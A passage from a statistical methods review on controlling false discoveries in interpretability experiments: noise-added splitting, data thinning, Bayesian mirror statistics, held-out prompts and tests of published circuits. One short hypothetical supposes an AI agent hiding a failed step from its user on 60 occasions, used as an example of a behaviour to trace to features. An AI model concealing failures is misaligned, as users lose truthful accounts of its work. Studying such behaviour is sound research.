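For normal data, a variance estimated from 50 prompts has a standard error of about 20% of its true value, compared with 10% for 200 prompts. Some candidates therefore get too much noise and others too little, and these errors do not cancel in the tail. With 50 prompts, about 0.10% of null estimates are more than 3.5 estimated standard errors from zero, compared with 0.05% of draws from a normal distribution. Neufeld and colleagues similarly object to plugging in an estimated variance, because splitting a single observation is most useful in small samples, where the variance estimate is least reliable.

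### One variance or the whole covariance matrix

The researcher needs only the variance of a candidate's estimate to make that candidate's u and v independent. This is enough to make every null candidate's mirror statistic symmetric around zero.

Some procedures need more, because they use the first estimates of all the candidates to decide how to treat each one. For example, a researcher might discard unpromising candidates or model the correlations between effects before looking at the second estimates. Candidate A's second estimate then has to be independent of candidate B's first, and the covariance between them is

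Cov(b_A, b_B) − Cov(W_A, W_B).

If γ = 1 and two candidates' original estimates have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, drawing the noise separately for each candidate leaves a correlation of 0.25 between one candidate's first new estimate and the other's second. Removing this correlation requires noise with the same covariances as the original estimates. Rasines and Young give a version of the method for any known covariance matrix.

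For 32,768 features, that matrix has about 537 million distinct entries, but the researcher doesn't have to write it out. It is enough to store the change in score for every feature and prompt, then do the following:

1. Draw one random weight for each prompt from a standard normal distribution.
2. For each feature, subtract its average change from its change on every prompt.
3. Multiply each result by that prompt's weight, add them up, and divide by the number of prompts.

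Because all the features share the same weights, the covariances of their noise almost exactly match those estimated from the data. If the weights are instead +1 for a random half of the prompts and −1 for the rest, the noise is exactly D, and the method is the same as splitting the prompts in half.

Neither kind of noise protects against an unusual batch of prompts, because such a batch shifts many of the original estimates together before the noise is added.

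### Regressions with few or influential observations

Adding noise is not equivalent to splitting the data in regression, where some observations carry much more information than others. The researcher adds noise to each observation's outcome and leaves the explanatory variables unchanged, so every observation appears in both versions of the data.

Leiner and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 16 observations and 20 variables, in which one observation had far larger values than the rest. Splitting the data puts that observation in only one half, so the two halves can lead to very different fitted models. Over 500 repetitions, adding noise selected the relevant variables with higher power and precision than splitting did, and gave narrower confidence intervals. With larger samples and less extreme observations, the two methods performed about equally well.

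Rasines and Young found that adding noise had the largest advantage over splitting the data when there were many variables and few observations. They simulated 200 observations with ten real effects and compared each method with selection on the full, unaltered data. With 1,000 uncorrelated variables, selection on half of the data yielded 49% as many true discoveries as selection on the full data, while selection on the noisy version yielded 82%. With 30 variables and knockoffs as the selection method, the figures were 90% and 94%.

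Results also varied less between random draws with added noise than with data splitting. In another simulation with 50 variables, each dataset was split 50 times and used to make 50 noisy versions. Knockoffs selected a variable with a true coefficient of 0.8 in 77% of the splits and 98% of the noisy versions.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten show a similar benefit for regression trees, which sort observations into groups and estimate an average for each. If the data are split in two, a group found in one part may have no members in the other, so its average cannot be estimated from that part. Adding noise instead keeps every observation in its group. Their simulations used the true variance, which a researcher would not normally know.

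A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that fires on only three prompts would have no chance of passing a large screen, whether we split the prompts or add noise. Splitting can put all three prompts in the same half. Adding noise would keep them in both estimates, but an average with only three nonzero changes can be at most about 1.7 estimated standard errors from zero, however large the changes are.

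The advantages in regression could matter for an interpretability study that ablates random sets of heads together and estimates each head's contribution by regression, but they do not apply to a study that ablates candidates one at a time and averages the results.

### A randomised mirror statistic

In *A Computationally Efficient Approach to False Discovery Rate Control and Power Maximisation*, Molinari and Thoresen (2024) combine added noise with the mirror statistic in regression. They add noise to the outcome to make one version and subtract it to make another. A penalised regression on the first version selects variables, and an ordinary regression on the second re-estimates their coefficients. A mirror statistic based on the sum then combines the two sets of coefficients.

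They first repeated simulations by Dai and colleagues, with 800 observations and 2,000 variables, 50 of which mattered. They ran each setting 50 times at a target FDR of 10%. Their randomised method, a single split and multiple splitting all controlled the FDR on average. The randomised method had about as much power as the others and often slightly more. Multiple splitting had no clear advantage in power over a single split, although Dai and colleagues had usually found one.

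The differences were larger when more variables mattered. When 20% of the variables mattered, both splitting methods began to exceed the target FDR, and a single split had very little power. The randomised method kept the FDR at the target and had the most power, particularly for correlations up to 0.5. Its lead was even larger when 30% of the variables mattered.

The number of observations probably explains much of this. With 20% of 2,000 variables active, there are 400 coefficients to estimate, but each half of the data has only 400 observations, which is too few for an ordinary regression to estimate them reliably. The randomised method can use all 800 observations.

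The randomised method is also faster than repeated splitting and uses less memory. For 10,000 variables and 300 observations, it took about 4 seconds and 0.7 GB, while 50 splits took 45 seconds and over 7 GB. The time saved would matter little in an ablation study, where running the model takes most of the computing time.

Molinari and Thoresen also tested the method when its assumptions fail. Supplying too small a variance pushed the FDR above its target, while supplying too large a variance made the method conservative. In a harder simulation, with 200 observations and 1,000 variables, the penalised regression missed some of the 50 real effects. The FDR rose because null variables correlated with the missed ones can pick up their effects, so the null variables' coefficients no longer centre on zero.

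Finally, they used the method to look for genes whose activity is linked to levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, using data on 13,967 genes in 251 people. The penalised regression selected 30 genes, and the full method kept two. Both have plausible biological links to blood fats, but the cutoff rule left out the added 1. If the rule had included it, the method could not have reported only two genes at a target false discovery rate of 10%.

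### Counts and single yes-or-no outcomes

Splitting normal data requires knowing the variance, but some other kinds of data can be split without it. Suppose an ablated model produces a rare word 12 times in a long text. The researcher flips a coin to assign each occurrence to one of two groups, and gets counts of 7 and 5. If the original count has a Poisson distribution, which suits rare and independent events, the two new counts are independent and each has half the original mean.

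*Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics* (Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues, 2023) developed a general version called data thinning. It splits an observation into independent parts from which the original can be reconstructed exactly. The random mechanism that creates the parts must not depend on the unknown quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

The recipe works backwards from independent parts to a summary that contains all their information about the unknown quantity, known as a sufficient statistic. Given this summary, the distribution of the parts no longer depends on the unknown quantity, so a researcher who observes only the summary can generate suitable parts at random. Data splitting is a special case in which the summary is the full list of observations in sorted order, and the researcher assigns them to the parts at random.

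| Type of observation | What the researcher must know | Can it yield independent, informative parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The variance | Yes |
| Poisson count | Nothing further | Yes |
| Number of successes in several trials | The number of trials | Yes |
| Negative binomial count, which varies more than a Poisson count | The amount of extra variation | Yes |
| Uniform between 0 and an unknown maximum | Nothing further | Yes |
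| One normal value with unknown mean and variance | – | No |
| One yes-or-no outcome | – | No |

A yes-or-no outcome cannot be split into two independent parts that both carry information about θ, the probability of "yes". The researcher generates the parts by one random rule after a "yes" and another after a "no", so the probability of any pair of parts is a weighted average with weights θ and 1 − θ, which is linear in θ. The same is true of the probability of each part alone. If the parts are independent, the probability of a pair is the product of the probabilities of its two parts. If both parts also carried information about θ, some of these products would contain a θ² term and so could not be linear.

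Leiner and colleagues' data fission covers such cases by allowing the two parts to be dependent, as long as the distribution of one given the other is known. For a yes-or-no outcome, the first part is a copy that the researcher reverses with probability p, and the second is the original. If p = 0.2 and "yes" and "no" are equally likely, the original has an 80% chance of being "yes" when the copy is "yes" and a 20% chance when the copy is "no".

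We cannot treat these parts as independent in a mirror statistic. Over many prompts, the average of the copies and the average of the originals would have a correlation of 0.6, so both would be above their expected values, or both below, about 70% of the time.

Neufeld and colleagues found a related problem in Leiner and colleagues' own example, a logistic regression. In a simulation with 500 outcomes and 50 predictors, none of which had an effect, the p-values of the selected predictors should have been evenly spread between 0 and 1 but were not. The analysis had ignored how the original depends on the copy. Adding a known constant to the regression equation, with one value when the copy is "yes" and another when it is "no", corrected this. In a further simulation with three real effects, 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficients of selected predictors 94 to 95% of the time.

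In an ablation study, the researcher can usually avoid the difficulty by dividing the prompts, since there are many yes-or-no outcomes, or by using a continuous score instead.

### Two draws from a posterior distribution

Molinari and Thoresen later dropped both the splitting and the added noise. *False Discovery Rate Control via Bayesian Mirror Statistic* fits a single Bayesian model to all the data. The model combines a prior distribution for each coefficient with the data to give a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is. The prior pulls coefficients strongly towards zero unless the data support a larger value.

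The method then selects variables in four steps:

1. Draw two values at random from a coefficient's posterior distribution and compute the mirror statistic |sum| − |difference|. Repeat this many times for every coefficient.
2. Use the mirror rule to find a cutoff.
3. Calculate each variable's inclusion probability, the share of its mirror statistics above the cutoff.
4. Select the variables with the highest inclusion probabilities, as long as the average of one minus these probabilities is at most the target FDR.

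The two draws are independent given the posterior, but they share any error in the posterior itself. Suppose a null coefficient has a normal estimate b with variance σ², and the prior does not pull it towards zero. The posterior is then centred on b with variance σ². Over repeated studies, the two draws have a correlation of 0.5, so they have the same sign two thirds of the time, whereas a mirror statistic needs them to have the same sign half the time.

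Shrinking the estimate towards zero reduces this imbalance. If a normal prior shrinks b to a tenth of its value, the correlation falls to 0.09 and the signs match 53% of the time. Controlling the FDR therefore depends on a prior that shrinks null coefficients almost to zero while leaving real effects large enough to find.

The mirror rule needs the estimates of null coefficients to be symmetric around zero. The paper argues that approximating each posterior with a normal distribution guarantees this, but a normal distribution is symmetric around its own centre, and only the shrinkage puts that centre at zero. The approximation also ignores correlations between coefficients in the posterior. The paper leaves a formal proof of FDR control to future work, so the evidence for FDR control comes from simulations.

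Those simulations used 30 datasets per setting and a target FDR of 10%. In a linear regression with 300 observations, 1,000 variables and 50 real effects, the Bayesian method kept the FDR below the target and found about 70% of the real effects. A single data split failed to control the FDR. Knockoffs built from the true distribution of the variables found nearly all the effects, but that distribution is rarely known in practice. The Bayesian method also found about 70% of the effects in regressions with yes-or-no outcomes and with counts. In a model with five repeated measurements on each of 100 subjects, it found only about 35%.

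A researcher could fit a similar model to thousands of ablation effects. The FDR would then depend on how well the prior described the mixture of null and causal features, which is one of the things the researcher is running the screen to learn.

### When the direction is known in advance

A mirror statistic uses one estimate to predict the direction of an effect and a second to check the prediction. A researcher who can predict every direction before seeing the results needs only the second estimate and can use all the prompts for it.

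For example, a researcher may expect that ablating each candidate feature will lower the probability of a particular word. Let x be a candidate's estimated effect divided by its standard error, with positive values meaning an effect in the predicted direction. If null estimates are symmetric around zero, then for any positive t, about as many null candidates have x above t as below −t. The researcher can therefore apply the knockoff+ cutoff to x instead of to knockoff scores, and report every candidate with x at or above that cutoff.

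*Optimal Rates and Tradeoffs in Multiple Testing* (2017) credits this method to Arias-Castro and Chen and calls it the Barber-Candès procedure, after the two statisticians who introduced knockoffs. The method requires real effects to be positive and the null distribution to be at least nearly symmetric, but its shape can otherwise be unknown. *Communication-Efficient Distribution-Free Inference Over Networks* (2023) gives the rule with the added 1, which keeps the FDR at or below its target. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) uses the procedure as a baseline, applying it to t-statistics calculated from all the repeated measurements for each unit. An ablation study could similarly calculate a t-statistic for each feature from all its prompts.

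Knowing the direction increases power considerably. In the running example, the mirror statistic with the added 1 finds about 52 of the 328 causal features. If all their effects go in the predicted direction, the one-sided rule finds about 80. The gain comes from the prediction, so BH with one-sided p-values would also find more, about 86.

Wrongly predicting the direction of a causal feature's effect reduces power but does not invalidate the result. Suppose 400 candidates have x above t and 20 null candidates have x below −t. Ignoring the added 1, the estimated false share is 5%. If another 60 candidates fall below −t because they have strong effects in the unexpected direction, the estimate rises to 80/400, or 20%. The list would then fail a 10% target, even though only about 5% of it is false.

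Asymmetry is a bigger problem here than in a mirror statistic based on two halves of the prompts. If null estimates are positive 55% of the time, the signs from two halves still match only 50.5% of the time, but a single estimate matches a predicted positive sign 55% of the time. Ablating almost any attention head lowers the score a little, so a researcher who predicts that effect may report ordinary heads as discoveries.

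The predictions also have to come from data not used for the test. Guo and colleagues found that gradients usually give the right direction, but a gradient computed on the test prompts shares their chance variation, so it would tend to agree with the sign of a null feature's estimate. The researcher could instead compute gradients on a small separate set of prompts and keep the rest for ablation. This is still data splitting, but predicting the directions requires no ablations.

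## New prompts, repeated runs and held-out confirmation

Researchers can rerun a language model from exactly the same starting point as often as they like, which few other objects of scientific study allow. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts and doctors cannot undo a treatment to get another independent result. A second run can provide the second estimate that a mirror statistic needs, but only if it resamples whatever could have made the first estimate wrong by chance. For most claims, that is the choice of prompts, so the second run needs new ones.

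### Running the same prompts twice

The simplest way to repeat a run is to ablate the same feature on the same prompts. When Huang reran the three configurations of the head-ablation audit, the result files matched byte for byte apart from the recorded time. Two such runs give b₁ = b₂, so no mirror statistic M can be negative. The mirror rule then reports almost every feature, with or without the added 1.

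In some experiments, a second run uses new random draws. In resample ablation, the researcher can choose new donor prompts at random to supply the replacement activations. If the score depends on text the model generates, the researcher can sample new answers. The estimates from the two runs then differ, but they are still not independent.

Write a null candidate's estimate as

b = A + E.

A is the error from the choice of prompts, and E is the error from the particular donors or answers. A second run on the same prompts has a new E but the same A, so the correlation between the two estimates is

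r = Var(A) / [Var(A) + Var(E)].

Wang splits the variance of benchmark scores in the same way, into "data variance" from the questions and "prediction variance" from the sampled answers.

If A and E contribute equally, r is 0.5, and a null candidate's signs match two thirds of the time. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) derives such probabilities from geometry. The two estimates behave like projections of one random vector onto two directions separated by an angle of arccos(r), and the probability that their signs differ is that angle divided by 180 degrees. For r = 0.5 the angle is 60 degrees, so the signs differ a third of the time. Null candidates with positive M therefore outnumber those with negative M by two to one, and the mirror rule counts only half of the false discoveries.

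The undercount is much worse among candidates with a large M, which are the only ones a screen reports. The table gives expected numbers for the 32,440 null candidates in the running example. It uses the sum version of M, with the cutoff in standard errors of one estimate.

| Cutoff for M | Null candidates above the cutoff | Null candidates below minus the cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21,627 | 10,813 | 2 |
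| 2 | 7,950 | 1,210 | 7 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 82 | 33 |
| 4 | 680 | 2 | over 300 |

If we add the 328 causal features, and each of the two estimates is as precise as the single estimate in the running example, the rule with a target of 10% would report about 6,400 features. About 95% of them would be null.

More repetition makes this worse. Averaging over ten donors per prompt in each run cuts Var(E) to a tenth, which raises the correlation from 0.5 to 0.91. A null candidate's estimates then have the same sign 86% of the time.

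Noise in the sampled answers can keep the correlation low. When Wang compared pairs of models on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the sampled answers, which implies a correlation below 0.2. An ablation study also compares two models, one intact and one altered, on the same questions, so its correlation could be similar. But in the earlier example of noise with too small a variance, a correlation of 0.11 made 35% of the list false.

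Repeated runs can still make one estimate more precise. The researcher can average each prompt's runs into a single number and then treat the prompts as the independent draws. This removes most of E but leaves A unchanged.

### A claim about these prompts only

A is an error only if the claim extends beyond the prompts tested. As an example of a narrower claim, Wang gives a driving test with public questions, where a learner needs to know only those questions. In Asiaee's terms, the tested prompts are then the whole population of prompts. The null hypothesis for resample ablation is that the average effect on these prompts, over all possible donors, is zero. Two runs with separately drawn donors give independent estimates of that average, so a mirror statistic can be computed from them if the donor errors are symmetric.

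The same numbers can lead to opposite conclusions for the two kinds of claim. Wang describes two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Suppose that each model always gives the same answer to a given question, and that the model with 50 right is the other model with a feature ablated. On those 100 questions, the ablation certainly reduces the number of correct answers by two. But the number of correct answers in a fresh draw of 100 questions would vary with a standard deviation of about 5, so the difference is very weak evidence about other questions.

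### Gradients, training seeds and second dictionaries

Although a gradient estimate and a real ablation are different measurements, they can't be paired in a mirror statistic when they use the same prompts, because they share A and agree too often. Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91 to 97% of cases. If gradients agree with ablations nearly as often for null candidates, around nine in ten null candidates will have a positive M.

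The pairing works if the gradient and the ablation use different prompts. The original data-splitting method of Dai and colleagues allows a different estimation procedure on each half. Only one of the two estimates has to be symmetric for a null candidate, so the gradient can be biased as long as the ablation estimate is symmetric. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *A Scale-free Approach for False Discovery Rate Control in Generalized Linear Models*, note that multiplying every mirror statistic by the same constant leaves the selection unchanged. So with the product version of M, the gradient and the ablation do not need a common scale.

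This design would halve the number of ablations, because one backward pass per prompt gives gradients for every candidate. It would have less power to detect features whose gradients point the wrong way. Nobody appears to have tried it on a language model.

Retraining the network with another random seed produces a network with different parts, so it does not give a second estimate of the same effect. Huang repeated the audit on DistilGPT2 and found a different set of top heads, as expected. Huang treats the repeat audit as a second test of the procedure, not as evidence that any particular head has the same role in both models.

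A second sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same model is more closely comparable, since a researcher can match its features to the first set by direction. If the researcher measures both sets on the same prompts, the measurements again share A. With separate prompts, M is symmetric whenever either member of a matched pair is null, so the rule tests for features whose effects appear in both SAEs. That is a stricter claim than the original one, and a causal feature with no counterpart in the second SAE cannot pass.

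### When new prompts are independent

New prompts do renew A. Huang's copying task draws four words at random from a fixed pool, so changing the random seed gives a fresh sample from the same population. Generating a second set is equivalent to generating twice as many prompts and splitting them, but neither half has to be small. Huang's larger run, with 500 prompts per task, took about seven minutes on an ordinary CPU.

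Estimates from two sets of prompts are independent only if everything that varies in the population is redrawn for the second set. Guo and colleagues built their name-completion prompts from seven sentence templates in two name orders, with interchangeable names, 13 places and 14 objects. New names and places give independent estimates for a claim about those seven templates, but not for a claim about name completion in general, because both sets of prompts share the error from the choice of templates.

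That error can dominate even when templates seem unimportant. Suppose that differences between templates account for 10% of the variance in a feature's effect from prompt to prompt, and each set has 1,000 prompts spread evenly over the seven templates. The variance of each average, as a fraction of the variance for a single prompt, is

0.1/7 + 0.9/1,000 = 0.0143 + 0.0009.

The two sets share the first term, so their estimates have a correlation of 0.94, and the two estimates for a null candidate have the same sign 89% of the time.

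Switching to new templates avoids this problem but may change the population. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified the most important connections in GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement. The templates fell into two groups, and the connections for one group had almost no overlap with those for the other. A feature could be causal under one template and irrelevant under another, and its average effect would depend on the mix of templates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites related evidence that the known circuit for name completion fails systematically on some harmless inputs.

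Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that rewording matters less. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.80 for circuits found with paraphrased prompts and 0.56 for circuits found with bootstrap samples, which redraw prompts from the original dataset with replacement. The two studies are hard to compare because Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets before choosing connections and did not paraphrase the subject-verb task. Researchers who add templates would do well to report effects for each template before pooling them.

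New prompts can also be too similar to the old ones. Guo and colleagues removed ten evaluation prompts that also appeared among their selection prompts, but near-duplicates are harder to define. They randomly split their 1,020 prompts about the capitals of 51 countries into 832 for selection and 188 for evaluation. A country has about a 1% chance of having all 20 of its prompts in the selection set, so nearly every country appears in both sets. The evaluation prompts are a fair check for these countries and templates, but not for new ones. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals assume independence between groups of prompts and suggest treating templates as clusters in future work.

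### A behaviour known from 60 transcripts

For many behaviours that matter for safety, researchers have no generator of new prompts. Suppose an AI agent has hidden a failed step from its user on 60 known occasions, and a researcher wants to find the features responsible.

Running the agent again under the same conditions would give new transcripts from the right population. If it hides a failure in one session in 10,000, collecting another 60 cases would take about 600,000 sessions.

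Asking a language model to write 20 variants of each transcript takes far less work and gives 1,200 prompts, but there are still only 60 independent cases. If a feature's effect varies as much between transcripts as between variants of one transcript, two separate sets of 1,200 variants from the same 60 transcripts would give estimates with a correlation of 0.95. The researcher can still use variants to measure each transcript's effect more precisely, as long as all the variants of one transcript stay in the same half.

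A third option is to have a model invent scenarios and keep those in which the agent hides a failure. These can be independent draws, but they come from the population of scenarios that the model tends to write. The researcher could screen all 32,768 features on thousands of invented scenarios, then test the best 20 on the real transcripts. With 60 transcripts and a Bonferroni correction at a level of 0.05, testing 20 features gives 80% power to detect an average effect of about half a standard deviation. Testing all the features would give the same power for an effect of about 0.73 standard deviations. The real transcripts must play no part in writing the scenarios, because scenarios modelled on them could reproduce their accidental details.

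### Why selected effects are too large

Choosing features by their estimated effects makes those estimates too large, because a feature is more likely to be chosen when chance has raised its estimate. If 32,768 features all have an effect of zero and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05 logits, the largest estimate will be about 0.21 logits on average.

Selection also exaggerates real effects. Suppose each of the 328 causal features in the running example has a true effect of 0.10 logits, so that the standard error is about 0.036. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure at a target of 10% has a cutoff of about 3.7 standard errors, or 0.133 logits, so a causal feature can pass only if its effect is overestimated. The 59 causal features that pass have an average estimate of 0.152 logits, about 50% too high. BH limits the share of null features on the list but does not correct the effect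 estimates. Splitting the data for a mirror statistic does not correct them either, because both halves influence the selection.

Confidence intervals computed from the same data have the same error. In a review of inference after selection, Neufeld and colleagues simulated ordinary 90% intervals for whichever candidate had the largest measurement. When no candidate had a real effect, fewer than 1% of the intervals contained the true value. With a medium effect, 78% did. With a strong effect, 89% did, because the candidate with the largest true effect then nearly always had the largest measurement.

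A Bonferroni correction widens the intervals enough to give adequate coverage on average, but not in every case. In another simulation, one candidate had a true mean of 4 and the others had means of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The corrected intervals contained the winner's true mean in 98% of all datasets, but in only 81% of those where a candidate with no effect won. Ordinary intervals never contained it in those datasets. An analyst who relies on the corrected interval is therefore most likely to be misled about the size of the effect after choosing the wrong candidate.

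Estimating the effect on independent prompts solves this. However the researcher chose the feature, its new estimate is as likely to be too high as too low if the errors are symmetric, and an ordinary confidence interval has its usual coverage.

### How two studies kept prompts aside

Guo and colleagues randomly split 8,828 prompts, with 80% for selection and 20% for evaluation. They used the 7,063 selection prompts to determine which features counted as active, run the association tests and fix the candidates. They computed every gradient and ran every intervention on the evaluation prompts, of which 1,755 remained after the ten duplicates were removed. The prompts used to measure intervention effects were therefore separate from those used to choose the features. For steering, they set the size of the edit using the evaluation prompts, so they call those comparisons descriptive.

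A small evaluation split can leave too few comparable prompts for some analyses. Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, and most of their analyses required at least three such prompts. The antonym task had 74 evaluation prompts, but no three of them shared an answer and length, so those analyses excluded it.

Huang split the 200 copying prompts in half before measuring any effects, then chose the top five heads on one half and tested them on the other. The random control sets required no further model runs because they used the effects already measured for all 144 heads. Huang did not check whether another split would have selected different heads.

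The larger run was a further check, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome. The chosen heads again affected copying far more than random heads did, but the difference between the chosen heads' effects on copying and on arithmetic fell from 0.139 to 0.056 in log-probability. When a task's prompts are generated, such a check requires only computing time.

### Confirming a list after controlling the false discovery rate

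A held-out test can shorten a list that already meets its false discovery rate (FDR) target. In the running example, BH reports about 59 causal features and six or seven null ones. The researcher could test these 65 or so features on an equally large set of new prompts and keep those whose effect has the same direction as before and a one-sided p-value below 0.05. About 52 of the causal features would pass, along with fewer than one null feature on average.

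Confirmation takes very little computing time, because 65 features are 0.2% of the original 32,768. Even with ten times as many prompts, it would need about 2% as many ablations as the screen. There is little reason to skip it unless prompts are scarce, in which case every prompt kept for confirmation reduces the power of the screen.

The pass rate is also a check on the assumptions behind the first list. If the list is about 10% false, roughly 80% of its features should pass in this example. If strong dependence or inaccurate p-values had made half the list false, only about 46% would pass. In practice the researcher does not know the power of the second test, so a low pass rate could also mean the real effects are weak. Larger confirmation samples make the two explanations easier to tell apart.

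A researcher who tests a list of features on the confirmation prompts, changes the selection rule and tests the new list on the same prompts is using those prompts for selection, so the estimated effects are exaggerated again. If a generator produces the prompts, the researcher can avoid this by using a new seed for each attempt. New prompts still will not reveal an error that occurs on every prompt, such as the faulty head ablation that Huang found.

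## Testing circuits and their connections

The share of false discoveries in a list of features is simple to calculate because each feature counts as one discovery. Many interpretability papers report a circuit instead. Before controlling false discoveries among circuits, a researcher has to decide what counts as one discovery.

### Why circuits are hard to count

A circuit is a selection of a network's edges. Even Pythia-70M has 1,324 edges between its attention heads and other main components, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. There are 2^1,324 ways to select from them, a number with 399 digits. Many of these selections do not link the input to the output, but too many do to test them all.

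The possible circuits also overlap. Suppose ten edges reproduce a behaviour and twenty others make no difference. Adding any combination of the twenty to the ten gives another working circuit, so about a million circuits work. A list of all of them plus 1,000 that don't work would have a false discovery proportion of about 0.1%, but it would contain only one real finding, which is that the ten edges reproduce the behaviour.

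Whether a partly correct circuit counts as a false discovery depends on the claim being tested. A circuit in which 20 of 30 edges matter is a false discovery if the claim is that every edge matters, but not if the claim is that the circuit outperforms random ones.

Researchers usually find the circuit they report through a search. Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 random circuits, keeps the one that best matches the model on some prompts, and compares it with 100 new random circuits on the same prompts. The kept circuit will match the model better than nearly all of the new ones. As with features, a fair test needs prompts that the search did not use.

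### Edges, groups or declared circuits

Choosing a smaller unit makes the counting manageable.

| Unit | Null hypothesis | Number of tests | Meaning of a discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single edge | Cutting the edge does not change the score | One per edge, often thousands | The edge matters while the rest of the network is intact |
| Group of components | Ablating the whole group does not change the score | One per group | The group matters jointly |
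| Circuit declared in advance | The circuit does not outperform most random circuits | A handful | The circuit as a whole works better than chance |

Single edges suit the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure best, as long as the researcher tests them all against the same background. Automated searches usually don't keep that background fixed. ACDC, a widely used search method, removes edges one at a time and makes a removal permanent if the output stays close enough to the original. It therefore tests later edges in a different network from earlier ones. Testing every edge in the intact model avoids this problem, but redundant edges then appear to have no effect.

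Testing groups can reveal redundancy but gives less detail. A Bonferroni correction loses little power for a few declared circuits, but it does not protect against unnecessary edges inside a circuit. A sensible order is to screen groups, search within the ones that matter, and test the resulting circuit on new prompts.

### Six published circuits under test

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six previously published circuits. Two were synthetic, from small networks that a compiler built from known programs. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of Python code. The last two come from GPT-2 small. One performs the name-completion task, and the other completes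 "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

In three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has an ideal property, so a circuit passes if the test fails to reject it:

- Equivalence: the circuit scores higher than the full model on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%).
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the score of the remaining network is statistically independent of the full model's score.
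- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit changes its score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, in over 90% of comparisons.

To obtain irrelevant edges for the minimality test, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and then removed one of the new edges. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit, and applied a Bonferroni correction across the circuit's edges.

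| Circuit | Equivalence (prompts on which it beat the model) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | pass (identical to the model) | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail (3%) | pass (p = 0.67) | pass |
| Name completion | fail (24%) | fail (p = 0.01) | fail |
| Later year | fail (7%) | fail (p < 0.001) | fail |
| Docstring | fail (10%) | fail (p = 0.01) | unclear |

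The docstring result is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main text lists the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from the irrelevant ones.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a small sample makes a pass more likely. The induction data came from only 40 text sequences, which may be too few to reveal a dependence. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real departures from the ideal.

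The minimality test also controls a different error than a feature screen does. Its discoveries are unnecessary edges, so the Bonferroni correction limits the risk of calling a needed edge unnecessary, but not the number of unnecessary edges that stay in the circuit. A researcher could reverse the null hypothesis by assuming that each edge matters no more than an irrelevant one, then apply BH to the resulting p-values. The edges for which this null is rejected would form a list with a controlled false discovery rate (FDR), provided that the researcher uses new prompts and the added edges really are irrelevant. With 10,000 reference edges, this procedure could detect even a single necessary edge in a circuit of up to 1,000 edges at a target FDR of 10%.

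Two more flexible tests compare the candidate circuit with random circuits. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size. The null hypothesis of the sufficiency test is that the candidate has less than a 90% chance of matching the model's behaviour better than a random circuit does. With 100 random circuits, the candidate had to beat at least 96 to pass at the 0.05 level. The two GPT-2 circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30%.

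A candidate circuit passes the partial necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size at least 90% of the time. All four circuits passed when the random circuits contained only edges from outside the candidate, but the docstring circuit failed when they could contain any edge in the model.

Damage can be a misleading measure, however. Shi and colleagues removed edges by substituting activations from an altered prompt. For both GPT-2 circuits, doing this to the whole model caused less damage than doing it to the circuit alone. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero instead.

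A circuit can also outperform random circuits and still contain many edges it doesn't need. Removing about half of the edges in the later-year circuit at once, or a fifth of those in the name-completion circuit, had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

### How much circuits change between datasets

It is hard to call a circuit a discovery if it changes with every new sample of prompts. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets and repeated the entire circuit search on each. They studied name completion, subject-verb agreement and the later-year task in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The bootstrap circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72.

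New datasets from the same prompt generators gave a higher overlap of 0.79. In theory, two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size, so something besides random prompt selection probably contributed to the gap.

Some of the instability arises because an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a faster gradient-based estimate, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but a search then applies a cutoff, and small errors can move edges near it in or out of the circuit.

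Search settings can affect which circuit is found even more than the prompts do. For the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges. But the smaller circuit disagreed with the full model on 20% of prompts and the larger one on 19%, so this measure gives no reason to call either false.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. This is a useful check on chance variation, but a systematic error such as Huang's faulty ablation would also give stable results.

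### Do different circuits compute different things?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines the opposite possibility, that unstable circuits can all be right. Its main task is a longer version of Huang's copying task. In each condition, the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. Running ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

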